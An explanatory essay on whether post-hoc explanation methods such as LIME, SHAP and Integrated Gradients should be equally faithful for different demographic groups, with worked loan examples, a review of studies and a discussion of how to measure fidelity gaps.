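# Fairness as a Requirement on Post-hoc Explanations: Equal Quality Across Groups

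## Post-hoc explanations and the four goals set for them

Post-hoc explanation methods are separate programs that explain a trained machine-learning model's predictions after it has made them. The model is usually a black box, meaning that people cannot read its workings directly. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods, and people in medicine, finance and law increasingly use such tools. Researchers have mostly judged explanations on whether they match the model, survive small changes in the data, and are short enough to use. In 2022 two groups of researchers separately proposed a fourth test, that explanations should be equally good for women and men, or for people of different races. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) both reported that popular methods often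 fall short of this.

A model can be a black box because it has too many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to follow, or because its owner keeps it secret. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the usual reason for explaining such a model from the outside. A simple model is its own best explanation, but the most accurate models on large datasets are often complicated ones, such as deep neural networks, that even experts struggle to interpret. Getting both accuracy and an explanation therefore requires a second, simpler model that approximates the complicated one.

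The simpler model can reveal problems that an accuracy score doesn't show. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A classifier like that would probably do badly on posts from other sources.

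The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using interpretable models in the first place, points out that an explanation model that does not match the black box perfectly is wrong about some cases. Balagopalan and colleagues take up her point and add that those cases may fall in one group of people more than in another.

### How the main methods work

One invented loan applicant will illustrate all the methods. She earns 30,000 a year and owes 20,000. The bank's model puts her chance of repaying at 0.30, and the bank refuses anyone below 0.50. Suppose that, though nobody at the bank can see this, the model's output for a person with her income is 0.70 with no debt, drops by 0.04 for each thousand owed up to 10,000, and stays at 0.30 beyond that.

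LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a local surrogate model, meaning a simple model that imitates the black box around one case. On tabular data, the program makes a few thousand altered copies of the applicant by adding random noise to her features. It runs the black box on every copy and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant. Then it picks a small number of features and fits a weighted linear regression to the black box's outputs. The coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the simple model that makes the total of two terms as small as possible:

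$$\min_{g \in G}\;\Bigl[\,\sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)\Bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models. The first term adds up the squared differences between $f$ and $g$ over the altered copies $z$, each weighted by $w(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $x$ is the real case and $D$ is a distance. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out any $g$ that uses more than $K$ features.

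The coefficient LIME gives debt depends heavily on $\sigma$, which sets the width of the neighbourhood. If nearly all the weight is on copies with debts above 10,000, the black box's output hardly varies with debt among them, and the coefficient is near zero. A wider neighbourhood gives weight to copies with small debts, and the coefficient becomes negative. Neither coefficient is exactly a mistake, since the first describes what paying off a few hundred would do for her and the second describes what clearing most of the debt would do. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

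SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the average prediction over all applicants and divides the distance between that average and this applicant's prediction among her features. Say the average is 0.70. Knowing only her income would lower the expected output to 0.60, knowing only her debt would lower it to 0.50, and knowing both gives 0.30. (The example ignores all other features.) If income comes first, it accounts for −0.10 and debt for −0.30. If debt comes first, each accounts for −0.20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so income scores −0.15 and debt −0.25, and the two add up to the full drop of 0.40. For any number of features the score of feature $i$ is

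$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. These are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, no other division meets three conditions together: the scores sum to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

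In practice SHAP values are estimated, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature and most models cannot run with a feature missing. The software replaces the missing feature with values from other people. It commonly treats the features as independent, so it can pair her debt with incomes that hardly anyone with such a debt has. Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a weighted linear regression of the same form as LIME's. LIME's designers picked their weights by rule of thumb, and the regression does not return Shapley values with those weights. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make it do so.

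Gradient methods work from inside the model. The gradient of the output with respect to debt is the rate at which the output changes when debt changes slightly. The plainest methods report this rate, or the rate times the feature's value, and for the loan applicant they fail. Her debt lies on the flat stretch, so the gradient there is zero and debt gets no score at all, although with no debt she would have had 0.70. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe this flaw and offer Integrated Gradients as the repair. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, and the method collects the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real case:

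$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline here is an applicant with the same income and no debt. The output falls by 0.04 per thousand of debt over the first half of the line and stays constant over the second half, so the average gradient is −0.02 per thousand. Multiplying this by the applicant's 20 thousand of debt gives debt a score of −0.40, which is the whole difference between the two predictions. The scores always add up to this difference, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

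SHAP gave the same debt −0.25. The two figures differ because SHAP started from the average applicant and Integrated Gradients from the same applicant without debt. The methods can disagree even with a shared starting point. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Gradient methods also need access to the model's derivatives, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need only its outputs, so an outside auditor can use those two even if the owner will not disclose the model's internals.

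LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods give feature attributions, which score each feature's influence on one prediction. A global surrogate is a single simple model that imitates the black box for everybody. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, written with insurance pricing in mind, describes training the black box, running it on a new dataset, and then training an interpretable model to reproduce its predictions. The surrogate is trained only on those predictions, not on data about who actually repaid.

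For the bank, the surrogate might be a shallow decision tree with a branch such as "income under 35,000 and debt over 5,000: refuse". That gets the loan applicant right, since at her income the output crosses 0.50 at a debt of 5,000. Another common choice is a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature:

$$\theta(y) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i(x_i)$$

where $y$ is the prediction and $\theta$ a fixed transformation of it. A loan officer can look at the curve for debt and watch it fall and then level off. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) counts this as an advantage over trees, because each curve attributes an effect to its feature directly. The weakness is interactions. In the SHAP example debt cost the applicant 0.30 or 0.20 depending on whether her income was already in the account, and a sum of separate curves cannot express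 a dependence of that sort. It can only fit the best additive compromise and leave the rest out, which makes it wrong about somebody.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, applied transparent surrogates to real risk scores, including those of the lending platform Lending Club. They also trained a second transparent model on the actual outcomes and treated the differences between the two as clues to how the black box worked.

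### The four goals

Balagopalan and colleagues say that most post-hoc methods already aim for reliability, robustness and simplicity, and they promote a fourth goal.

Reliability means that an explanation is "accurate for the right reasons". If the bank's model rejected the woman because of her debt, an explanation that cites her job history is unreliable, however sensible it sounds. Such an explanation is dangerous because people often trust a model once they have seen an explanation of it. This goal is more often called faithfulness. Fidelity is a measured score for it, such as how often a surrogate's predictions match those of the black box.

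Simplicity means that the explanation uses few elements and includes only what a person needs to understand the model's behaviour. A cluttered explanation makes biases such as anchoring more likely, where people adjust too little from an early impression. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity often reduces faithfulness. For example, a list of two features cannot fully describe a model that uses forty.

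Papers on explanations use "robustness" in two senses. Balagopalan and colleagues mean that an explanation model should not rely on spurious patterns in its data and should still work when the data shift a little after training. If interest rates rise and next year's applicants carry somewhat more debt, the bank's surrogate should still match the black box. Most other papers mean that a small change in one person's input should not produce a very different explanation, which is usually measured as stability. The woman should get much the same explanation whether she owes 20,000 or 20,100. A method could be robust in one sense and not the other, so a result about robustness means little unless one knows which the researchers tested.

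The added goal is fairness, stated as "Explanation quality should not depend on group membership." A group here is a set of people who share a value of a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. MIT News' *In bias we trust?*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the requirement in terms of fidelity. In a dataset of men and women, fidelity should be very similar for both groups and close to the explanation model's overall fidelity.

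Other audits label the goals differently. Dai and colleagues measure fidelity, stability, consistency and sparsity on tabular data. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, uses the terms faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and calls the fourth goal subgroup fairness. The labels correspond roughly as follows.

| Goal | Balagopalan and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Dhaini and colleagues |
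| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | reliability | fidelity | faithfulness |
| Robustness | robustness (spurious patterns, shifted data) | stability; consistency | robustness (small input changes) |
| Simplicity | simplicity | sparsity | complexity |
| Equal quality across groups | fairness | no group-based disparity in quality | subgroup fairness |

Consistency is the hardest property to match to one of the four goals. Dai and colleagues use the term for whether a method returns similar explanations when someone runs it several times on the same input. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the loan applicant can differ although nothing about her has changed. Robustness is the closest goal, but it concerns changes to the input, and consistency involves none. (Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a different condition, which concerns changes to the model.) The definition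 of stability also varies a little between papers. Dai and colleagues average over random small changes to the input, while Dhaini and colleagues look for the small change that disturbs the explanation most.

Unlike the other goals, equal quality cannot be measured on its own. To test whether explanations are as good for women as for men, researchers must first choose a measure of faithfulness, robustness or simplicity. The papers use different measures. Balagopalan and colleagues measured only fidelity, so their evidence does not directly show whether explanations for one group are less stable or more complicated.

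### Fair decisions and fair explanations

The fourth goal borrows its form from group fairness, a family of standards that ask for some statistic of a model's predictions to be about equal across groups. (Individual fairness, by contrast, asks that similar people get similar predictions.) The simplest of the group standards is demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction. With $\hat{Y} = 1$ for approval and $A$ for the protected attribute, the demographic parity gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

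$$\mathrm{DP} = E[\hat{Y} \mid A = a] - E[\hat{Y} \mid A = b]$$

If the bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Other standards also use actual outcomes. Equalised odds, for example, compares approval rates between groups among the people who would repay, and separately among those who would not. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note the known result that when groups differ in their true repayment rates, a model cannot in general satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration (predicted chances that match actual frequencies) all at once. Demographic parity is convenient for studying surrogates because it can be computed without knowing who repaid, and surrogates aim to match the black box's predictions rather than the truth.

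The fairness of the bank's decisions is separate from the quality of its explanations. A model with no demographic parity gap can still come with explanations that describe it well for men and badly for women. Whether explanations help people detect an unfair model is a third question. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) studied this in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* by asking whether a surrogate shows the same unfairness as the black box it imitates.

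Popoola and Sheppard use "fair explanations" in yet another sense. They require that people who match on everything relevant to the task get the same explanations whatever their group. They picture two loan applicants who differ only in their group and who both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. If the model really works that way, truthful explanations for the two applicants have to differ. Popoola and Sheppard would call this unfair, but the explanations would meet the standard of Balagopalan and colleagues because they are equally accurate.

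## Whether equal quality should be required, and in what form

The two main arguments for requiring equal explanation quality concern harm and entitlement. The first is that poor explanations lead doctors, lenders and admissions officers to make worse decisions about the group whose cases are poorly explained. The second is that people have an independent claim to know why an institution decided as it did. The evidence for the first is weaker than the 2022 papers suggest, because nobody seems to have tested it directly on people. The second is harder to dismiss, but it supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone more clearly than it supports equality.

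### Harm through worse decisions

Dai and colleagues use a hospital example to illustrate the harm that unequal explanation quality can cause. Doctors diagnose patients with help from a model whose predictions each come with a post-hoc explanation. The model wrongly relies on information such as the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. For men, the explanations are accurate, so the doctors notice the zip code, distrust the model and use their own judgment. For women, the explanations wrongly point to fever and heart rate, which seem medically sound, so the doctors accept the predictions. As a result, women get more wrong diagnoses than men, even though the model has the same flaw for both.

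Dai and colleagues call this scenario stylized, and they ran no study with doctors. The scenario assumes that doctors read the explanations, understand what a zip code in the list implies, and then do better on their own. A trial published in JAMA in 2023 gives some reason to doubt that. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) adds that they worked in 13 states and that each saw six AI predictions. Half of the clinicians also got explanations, which were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

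Without any AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat-map explanations revealed the biases, for instance by highlighting low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, but they did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

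These explanations accurately described a bad model, as the men's explanations do in the hospital example. If doctors usually react like this, they would misdiagnose the men about as often as the women, and better explanations wouldn't protect the women. The trial doesn't settle this, because a heat map is probably harder to interpret than the words "zip code" and the researchers did not vary explanation quality between groups of patients.

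Balagopalan and colleagues tried to measure the harm by simulating law-school admissions. An imaginary admissions officer, who doesn't know the applicants' sex, sees a model's prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation, and admits those she expects to pass. The predictions came from models trained on real data about law students, among whom men and women passed at equal rates. The explanations' average fidelity was 85%, and the researchers moved the two groups away from that average by 0 to 15 points, repeating the simulation 20 times. If the groups are the same size, a 15-point shift means 100% fidelity for one and 70% for the other.

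Larger fidelity gaps produced larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that the unfairness of the explanations alone would cause over 200 wrong admissions or rejections among the 60,000 people who apply to law school in the United States each year.

The officer herself consists of four assumed probabilities of making the right decision:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
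| --- | --- | --- |
| Model is right | 92.81% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 64.97% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged beer reviews with the help of LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues justify the figures for poor explanations only by calling them "reasonable", and they assume that the officer will consider a low-fidelity explanation poor.

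Suppose the model is right about 90% of applicants. The officer then decides correctly 90.0% of the time with good explanations (0.9 × 92.81 + 0.1 × 64.97) and 87.8% of the time with poor ones. If fidelity is 100% for men and 70% for women, she is right about 90.0% of the men and 89.4% of the women. With 30,000 applicants of each sex, she makes about 200 more mistakes about women than about men, which is close to the published estimate. If fidelity were 85% for both groups, she would make the same total number of mistakes, but about 100 of them would be about men instead of women. In this calculation, only a higher average fidelity reduces the total, while the gap affects how the mistakes are divided between men and women.

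The table also contradicts the hospital example, in which a poor explanation conceals the model's flaw. In the simulation, when the model is wrong, the officer is more likely to decide correctly if the explanation is poor (68% against 64.97%), because Balagopalan and colleagues assume that a poor explanation makes her suspicious. With these numbers, poor explanations would improve decisions overall if the model were right less than about 52% of the time. If poor explanations conceal errors instead, the real harm could be larger than the simulated harm. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the result rests on strong assumptions and ask for studies with real users.

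Experiments suggest that explanations often encourage people to accept the model's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reports that in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no detectable gain overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely when it was wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy.

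If this holds generally, a group's outcomes depend on how convincing its explanations look and on how accurate the model is for that group. Fidelity measures neither of these. A group with faithful but unconvincing explanations could have better or worse outcomes than other groups, depending on whether the model's predictions for it were accurate enough to rely on.

No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have given people better explanations for one group than for another and compared their decisions about each group. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) kept explanation quality constant and left its effects to future research. The nearest study is probably *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). Its 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole, first on their own, then with AI recommendations,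 and then with recommendations plus a display of the model's ethnic bias, in varying order. The researchers copied each criminal history across sexes and races so that the profiles gave no reason to treat the groups differently.

The participants' decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the bias display than when they decided unaided. The improvement over plain AI recommendations was marginal, unsurprisingly, because the researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups. They also generated the bias figures at random, half of them low and half high. So people may be able to use a direct warning about a model's bias, but the participants were never given explanations that were worse for one group. To test the effect of such explanations, researchers could give reviewers faithful explanations for men and degraded ones for women, swap the groups for half of the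 reviewers, and count the errors reviewers make about each group.

### The claim to understand and contest a decision

A loan applicant has an interest in a correct explanation even if it makes no difference to the bank's decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how institutions make decisions about them to pursue their own interests and to hold those institutions to account when they go wrong.

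The applicant who owes 20,000 would get the loan if she paid off 15,000. If the explanation wrongly cites her job history, she may spend a year building it up and get refused again. If she complains, she will argue about the wrong fact. Dai and colleagues also mention that people may use an explanation to decide whether to contest a decision. None of this depends on a bank employee reading the explanation and spotting a flaw, so the discouraging results from the clinicians don't weaken the argument.

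Vredenburgh's reasons give each applicant a claim to an adequate explanation, whatever other people get, so they do not directly support a requirement of equal quality. A woman who receives a false explanation is no better off if men receive false ones too. Comparisons matter more when applicants compete. If a bank has a fixed sum to lend and men learn more reliably what to change before they reapply, men will get a larger share of the loans, even if the women's explanations are fairly good. The same applies to jobs and university places.

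Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a related right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one for judging creditworthiness or selecting job applicants, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. Article 86 sets no level of fidelity and doesn't mention equal quality across groups, so it is closer to a minimum standard than to an equality rule.

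Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on the high-risk category, so anyone invoking it should check the amended text for the date and any transitional rules.

Equal fidelity would satisfy only part of a requirement of equal quality. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard say that acting on an explanation should also be no harder for one group than for another, and that all groups should be equally able to understand, contest and use the explanations they receive. In their example, advice to increase one's income by $15,000 may be correct but useless to someone who faces barriers in the job market. They know of no metric for whether groups can understand and contest their explanations equally well,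 and think measuring this will require studies with the recipients.

### Objections and replies

A bank can close a fidelity gap by making the better explanations worse. Suppose fidelity is 95% for men and 85% for women. If the bank adds random errors to the men's explanations until their fidelity also falls to 85%, it meets the requirement of equal quality without helping anyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this levelling down. They argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that methods for making predictions fair often achieve parity this way, and they recommend minimum standards that would raise the worse-off groups instead.

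Few banks would add errors on purpose, but software that searches for the smallest gap may well choose a method that is bad for everyone unless its instructions rule that out. Balagopalan and colleagues expect a trade-off between the gap and overall fidelity, and suggest that it may be better to choose the explanation model that does best for its worst-served group. The objection therefore counts against using the gap as the only criterion, but not against measuring it.

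Another objection is that some differences between groups' explanations reflect real differences in how the model behaves. A requirement of equal quality already allows explanations to name different features for women and men. The harder case is a model that is more complicated for one group. Suppose its output for applicants over 30 falls steadily with debt, while its output for younger applicants depends on a combination of debt, income and type of contract. A short linear explanation will fit the older applicants better. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise expect that rare groups may be harder to approximate and will naturally have lower fidelity.

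Whatever the cause, a young applicant still receives a worse explanation. The bank chose the method and length of its explanations, and it could choose a richer method for the young, although equal fidelity may then conflict with equal simplicity. The objection does succeed against treating a gap as proof that the model is biased. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) draw that inference in *Fairness and Explainability*. In their example, a company hires equal proportions of two groups, but its model comes with better explanations for one group, which they take as a sign of bias in how the model decides.

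But the gap also depends on the explanation method. Balagopalan and colleagues found that it could vary greatly on the same dataset when they changed the method, so it is not a property of the model alone. Zhao and colleagues' measure of quality has a further problem. They remove the feature that the explanation ranks first and see how much the model's accuracy drops. If a model judged older applicants on debt alone and younger ones on several features that carry much the same information, removing the top feature would ruin the predictions for older applicants and barely affect those for younger ones, even if every explanation were true.

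People can also disagree about which groups to compare. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined SAIS, an AI system that assesses surgeons' skill, and grouped surgeons by the size of the prostate glands they operated on. For one skill, the explanations at the first hospital scored about 0.54 for one group and 0.47 for the other (higher is better). At a second hospital, both groups scored 0.63. At a third, the first group scored lower, with 0.58 against 0.63. Gland size is not a protected attribute, but a surgeon who gets worse feedback might reasonably care about it. Because the gap differed between hospitals, an audit at one cannot guarantee equal quality at another.

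Explanation quality can be equal across broad groups but differ within them. Suppose fidelity is 95% for white women and Black men, and 85% for white men and Black women, with equal numbers in each group. Women and men then both average 90%, as do Black and white applicants, so a bank that checks sex and race separately finds no gap. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't examine such combinations because their samples were too small.

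Every group standard for predictions has the same difficulty, and regulators use such standards anyway. It helps to fix the groups before looking at the results, because otherwise a bank could keep trying groupings until it found one without a gap. It also helps to start with the groups that discrimination law protects and to check combinations wherever there are enough people.

Cynthia Rudin's case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions leads to a more fundamental objection. According to Dai and colleagues, she argues that post-hoc explanations tend to be so unfaithful to the model that their usefulness is severely compromised. If she is right, no group should rely on these explanations, even if their quality is equal across groups.

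Rudin's argument for readable models is stronger where such a model predicts as well as the black box, because nobody then needs a separate explanation and no fidelity gap can arise. But a bank may buy its credit scores from a company that keeps the model secret, and an outside auditor can't replace a model that is already in use. Both still need to know whether the explanations they can get are good enough for each group, and they may not be. A minimum standard can take account of Rudin's view, because if no available method meets it for the worst-served group, the bank has a reason not to use the black box for these decisions.

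### Three forms of the requirement

A bank could aim for at least three things: the smallest gap in explanation quality between groups, a minimum quality for every group, or the highest possible quality for the worst-served group. Suppose it is choosing between four explanation methods for the same model and tests them on 800 men and 200 women. It measures fidelity as the share of people for whom the surrogate agrees with the model.

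| Method | Men | Women | Average over all 1,000 | Gap (points) | Men with a disagreement | Women with a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 80% | 95.2% | 19 | 8 | 40 |
| B | 82% | 82% | 82.0% | 0 | 144 | 36 |
| C | 91% | 88% | 90.4% | 3 | 72 | 24 |
| D | 97% | 86% | 94.8% | 11 | 24 | 28 |

A bank that looks only at the average will choose A, and the surrogate will be wrong about one woman in five. If the bank must meet strict equality, it will choose B, which is worse than D for both men and women, so the requirement causes levelling down even though nobody has deliberately made an explanation worse.

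Maximising worst-group fidelity selects C, where the worst-served group reaches 88%. This rule never selects a method that is worse for every group, but it allows large losses in one group for a small gain in another. Compared with D, method C produces disagreements for 4 fewer women and 48 more men. The rule allows any such exchange, however many men lose for each woman who gains. With only 200 women in the test, a difference of 4 could also easily be due to chance.

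With a minimum of 85%, both C and D are acceptable, and the bank can choose D for its higher average. The weakness of this rule is that somebody has to choose the minimum. At 87% only C would pass, and at 90% no method would. There is no general figure, and the sensible level depends on what people will do with the explanation. An applicant about to spend a year's savings on its advice needs a higher minimum than a developer looking for bugs. But a minimum is the only one of these rules that can reject every available method. Strict equality would accept a method that scored 50% for every group, and the worst-group rule would accept one that scored 60% for its worst group if the alternatives scored 55%.

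A minimum fits the right to an explanation best, since that right concerns what each person needs. But a minimum of 85% still leaves an 11-point gap under D, which matters when men and women compete for the same loans. The bank could first exclude every method below the minimum, then limit the gap allowed among the remaining methods. With a limit of 5 points, it would choose C. Applying the minimum first means the limit on the gap can never push the bank towards B.

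### Equal content as a rival demand

Popoola and Sheppard give their demand for equal content a formal definition. For any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}} = x,\, A = a\bigr) = P\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\mathrm{rel}} = x,\, A = b\bigr)$$

where $E(X)$ is the explanation, $A$ the protected attribute and $X_{\mathrm{rel}}$ the features that are relevant to the task. Among people who share the same relevant features, in other words, every explanation should be as common in one group as in the other. The relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies, so people must first agree on what counts as a proxy. Income differs between men and women, for example, but it also affects whether somebody can repay a loan.

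The survey presents the measures of Zhao and colleagues as partial versions of this condition, but in the original paper they measure gaps in quality. Zhao and colleagues considered comparing the content of the explanations but decided against it, because a difference in content isn't clearly a sign of bias and because judging which features matter in each field takes expert knowledge.

The survey also misstates Zhao and colleagues' formulas. It describes one measure that counts explanations above a fixed quality threshold and another that compares the average quality of whole groups. Zhao and colleagues actually rank all the explanations, keep the top K percent, and compare the share of each group that is included. Their second measure compares the groups' average quality only within that top K percent. With K at 20, the worst 80% of explanations have no effect on the average, so a bank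 can't use it to check whether its explanations meet a minimum quality for every group.

The survey also credits a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues with finding that SHAP and LIME explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. But Dai and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both describe the paper as presenting a method for tracing a model's unfairness to its features. Anyone who wants to cite it as evidence of unequal explanation quality would need to check the paper first.

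Equal quality and equal content can conflict. Suppose a bank's model refuses women who owe more than 10,000 and men who have spent less than two years in their job, and ignores everything else. A woman and a man each owe 20,000 and started their jobs six months ago, so the model refuses both. Faithful feature attributions trace her refusal to debt and his to job history. These explanations are equally good but differ in content.

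If the method gave debt as the reason for both of them, the explanations would be equal in content, but the man's would be false, because the bank would still turn him down if he paid off all his debt. The method could also give both features to both people, but then each explanation would include a reason that did not affect that person's decision.

The sensible way to satisfy both demands is to change the model. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) do this with GCIG, a method that adds a penalty during training. It computes Integrated Gradients for each person against more than one baseline, including the average woman and the average man with the same true outcome as that person. It then scales each set of scores to the same overall size and penalises the model for the difference between them. They report that this substantially reduced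 the differences in explanations, while accuracy stayed competitive with six other methods.

The penalty is probably not always detecting unequal treatment. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to everyone's score for each thousand of income and subtracts 0.02 for each thousand of debt. An applicant who will repay earns 30,000 and owes 20,000. Among people who repay, the average woman earns 35,000 and the average man 50,000, and both owe 10,000. Compared with the average woman, the applicant's income contributes −0.05 to the score and the debt contributes −0.20. Compared with the average man, each contributes −0.20. Debt therefore looks four times as important as income in the first comparison and equally important in the second, although the model applies the same formula to everyone.

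The penalty would therefore push this model to rely less on income simply because men and women differ in their average income. The survey's own formula for linear models shows this, since it multiplies each weight by the difference between the group averages. There may be good reasons to discourage a bank from relying on income, but they concern fair lending, not the quality of explanations.

A bank that wants its model to use the same reasoning for men and women still needs faithful explanations for both groups to check that it does. If the explanations rank debt first for women and job history first for men, either the model treats the groups differently or the explanation method misdescribes the model for one of them. Popoola and Sheppard's survey adds that an outsider who sees only a model's outputs can never certify equal reasoning, because the owner could build a model that behaves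 fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. Such a model would also mislead an auditor who measured fidelity only on artificial test cases. Comparing the explanations with the bank's actual decisions, separately for each group, might reveal the deception.

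## Measuring explanation quality group by group

To measure a gap in explanation quality, evaluators must decide which groups to compare, how to score an explanation, how to express the difference between groups, how to allow for chance, and how large a gap to treat as a problem. They should make all five decisions before seeing the results.

A bank needs to know each tested person's group even if the model never uses that information. It should also test a surrogate on people whose data wasn't used to train it, because a surrogate tends to match the black box best on its training data.

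### Measures of faithfulness

For a surrogate, the simplest measure is how often it agrees with the black box. Balagopalan and colleagues define fidelity as

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(B(x_i), E(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $B(x_i)$ is the black box's output for person $i$, $E(x_i)$ is the surrogate's, and $L$ is a performance metric. With accuracy as $L$, fidelity is simply this rate of agreement.

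Agreement between a surrogate and the model doesn't show that their reasons match. For the loan applicant who owes 20,000 and has a predicted 0.30 chance of repaying, a local surrogate that returned 0.30 regardless of the features would agree with the bank's refusal without explaining it.

Agreement also depends on how often the black box refuses each group. Suppose a surrogate matches 98% of refusals and 80% of approvals, for women and men alike. If the black box refuses 90% of women and 50% of men, fidelity is 96.2% for women and 89% for men. This gap of about 7 points comes entirely from the difference in refusal rates. Reporting agreement separately for approved and refused applicants would show this.

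Balagopalan and colleagues also use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random applicant whom the black box approved than to a random one whom it refused. A surrogate that gives everybody the same low score gets 0.5, however rare approvals are. But if the black box approves 10 of 200 women, each of those 10 accounts for a tenth of the women's figure, so it will vary a lot from sample to sample. AUROC also does not depend on the cut-off for approval, so a surrogate that ranks the women correctly but scores them all too low could refuse women whom the black box approves and still get a perfect 1.0.

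Feature attributions need other measures, since they usually contain no separate decision to compare. If the black box is really a simple model with known weights, an auditor can check whether the explanation picks out the features with the largest weights. Dai and colleagues call this ground truth fidelity:

$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}(k, w) \cap \mathrm{top}(k, \omega)\,|}{k}$$

where $w$ contains the explanation's scores, $\omega$ the model's weights, and $\mathrm{top}(k,\cdot)$ the $k$ features with the largest values.

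The correct explanation of a prediction may differ from person to person, though, while the weights are the same for everyone. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) criticise overlap measures for this reason in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. They also point out that an explanation gets the same score whether a model's two weights are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.99 and 0.01.

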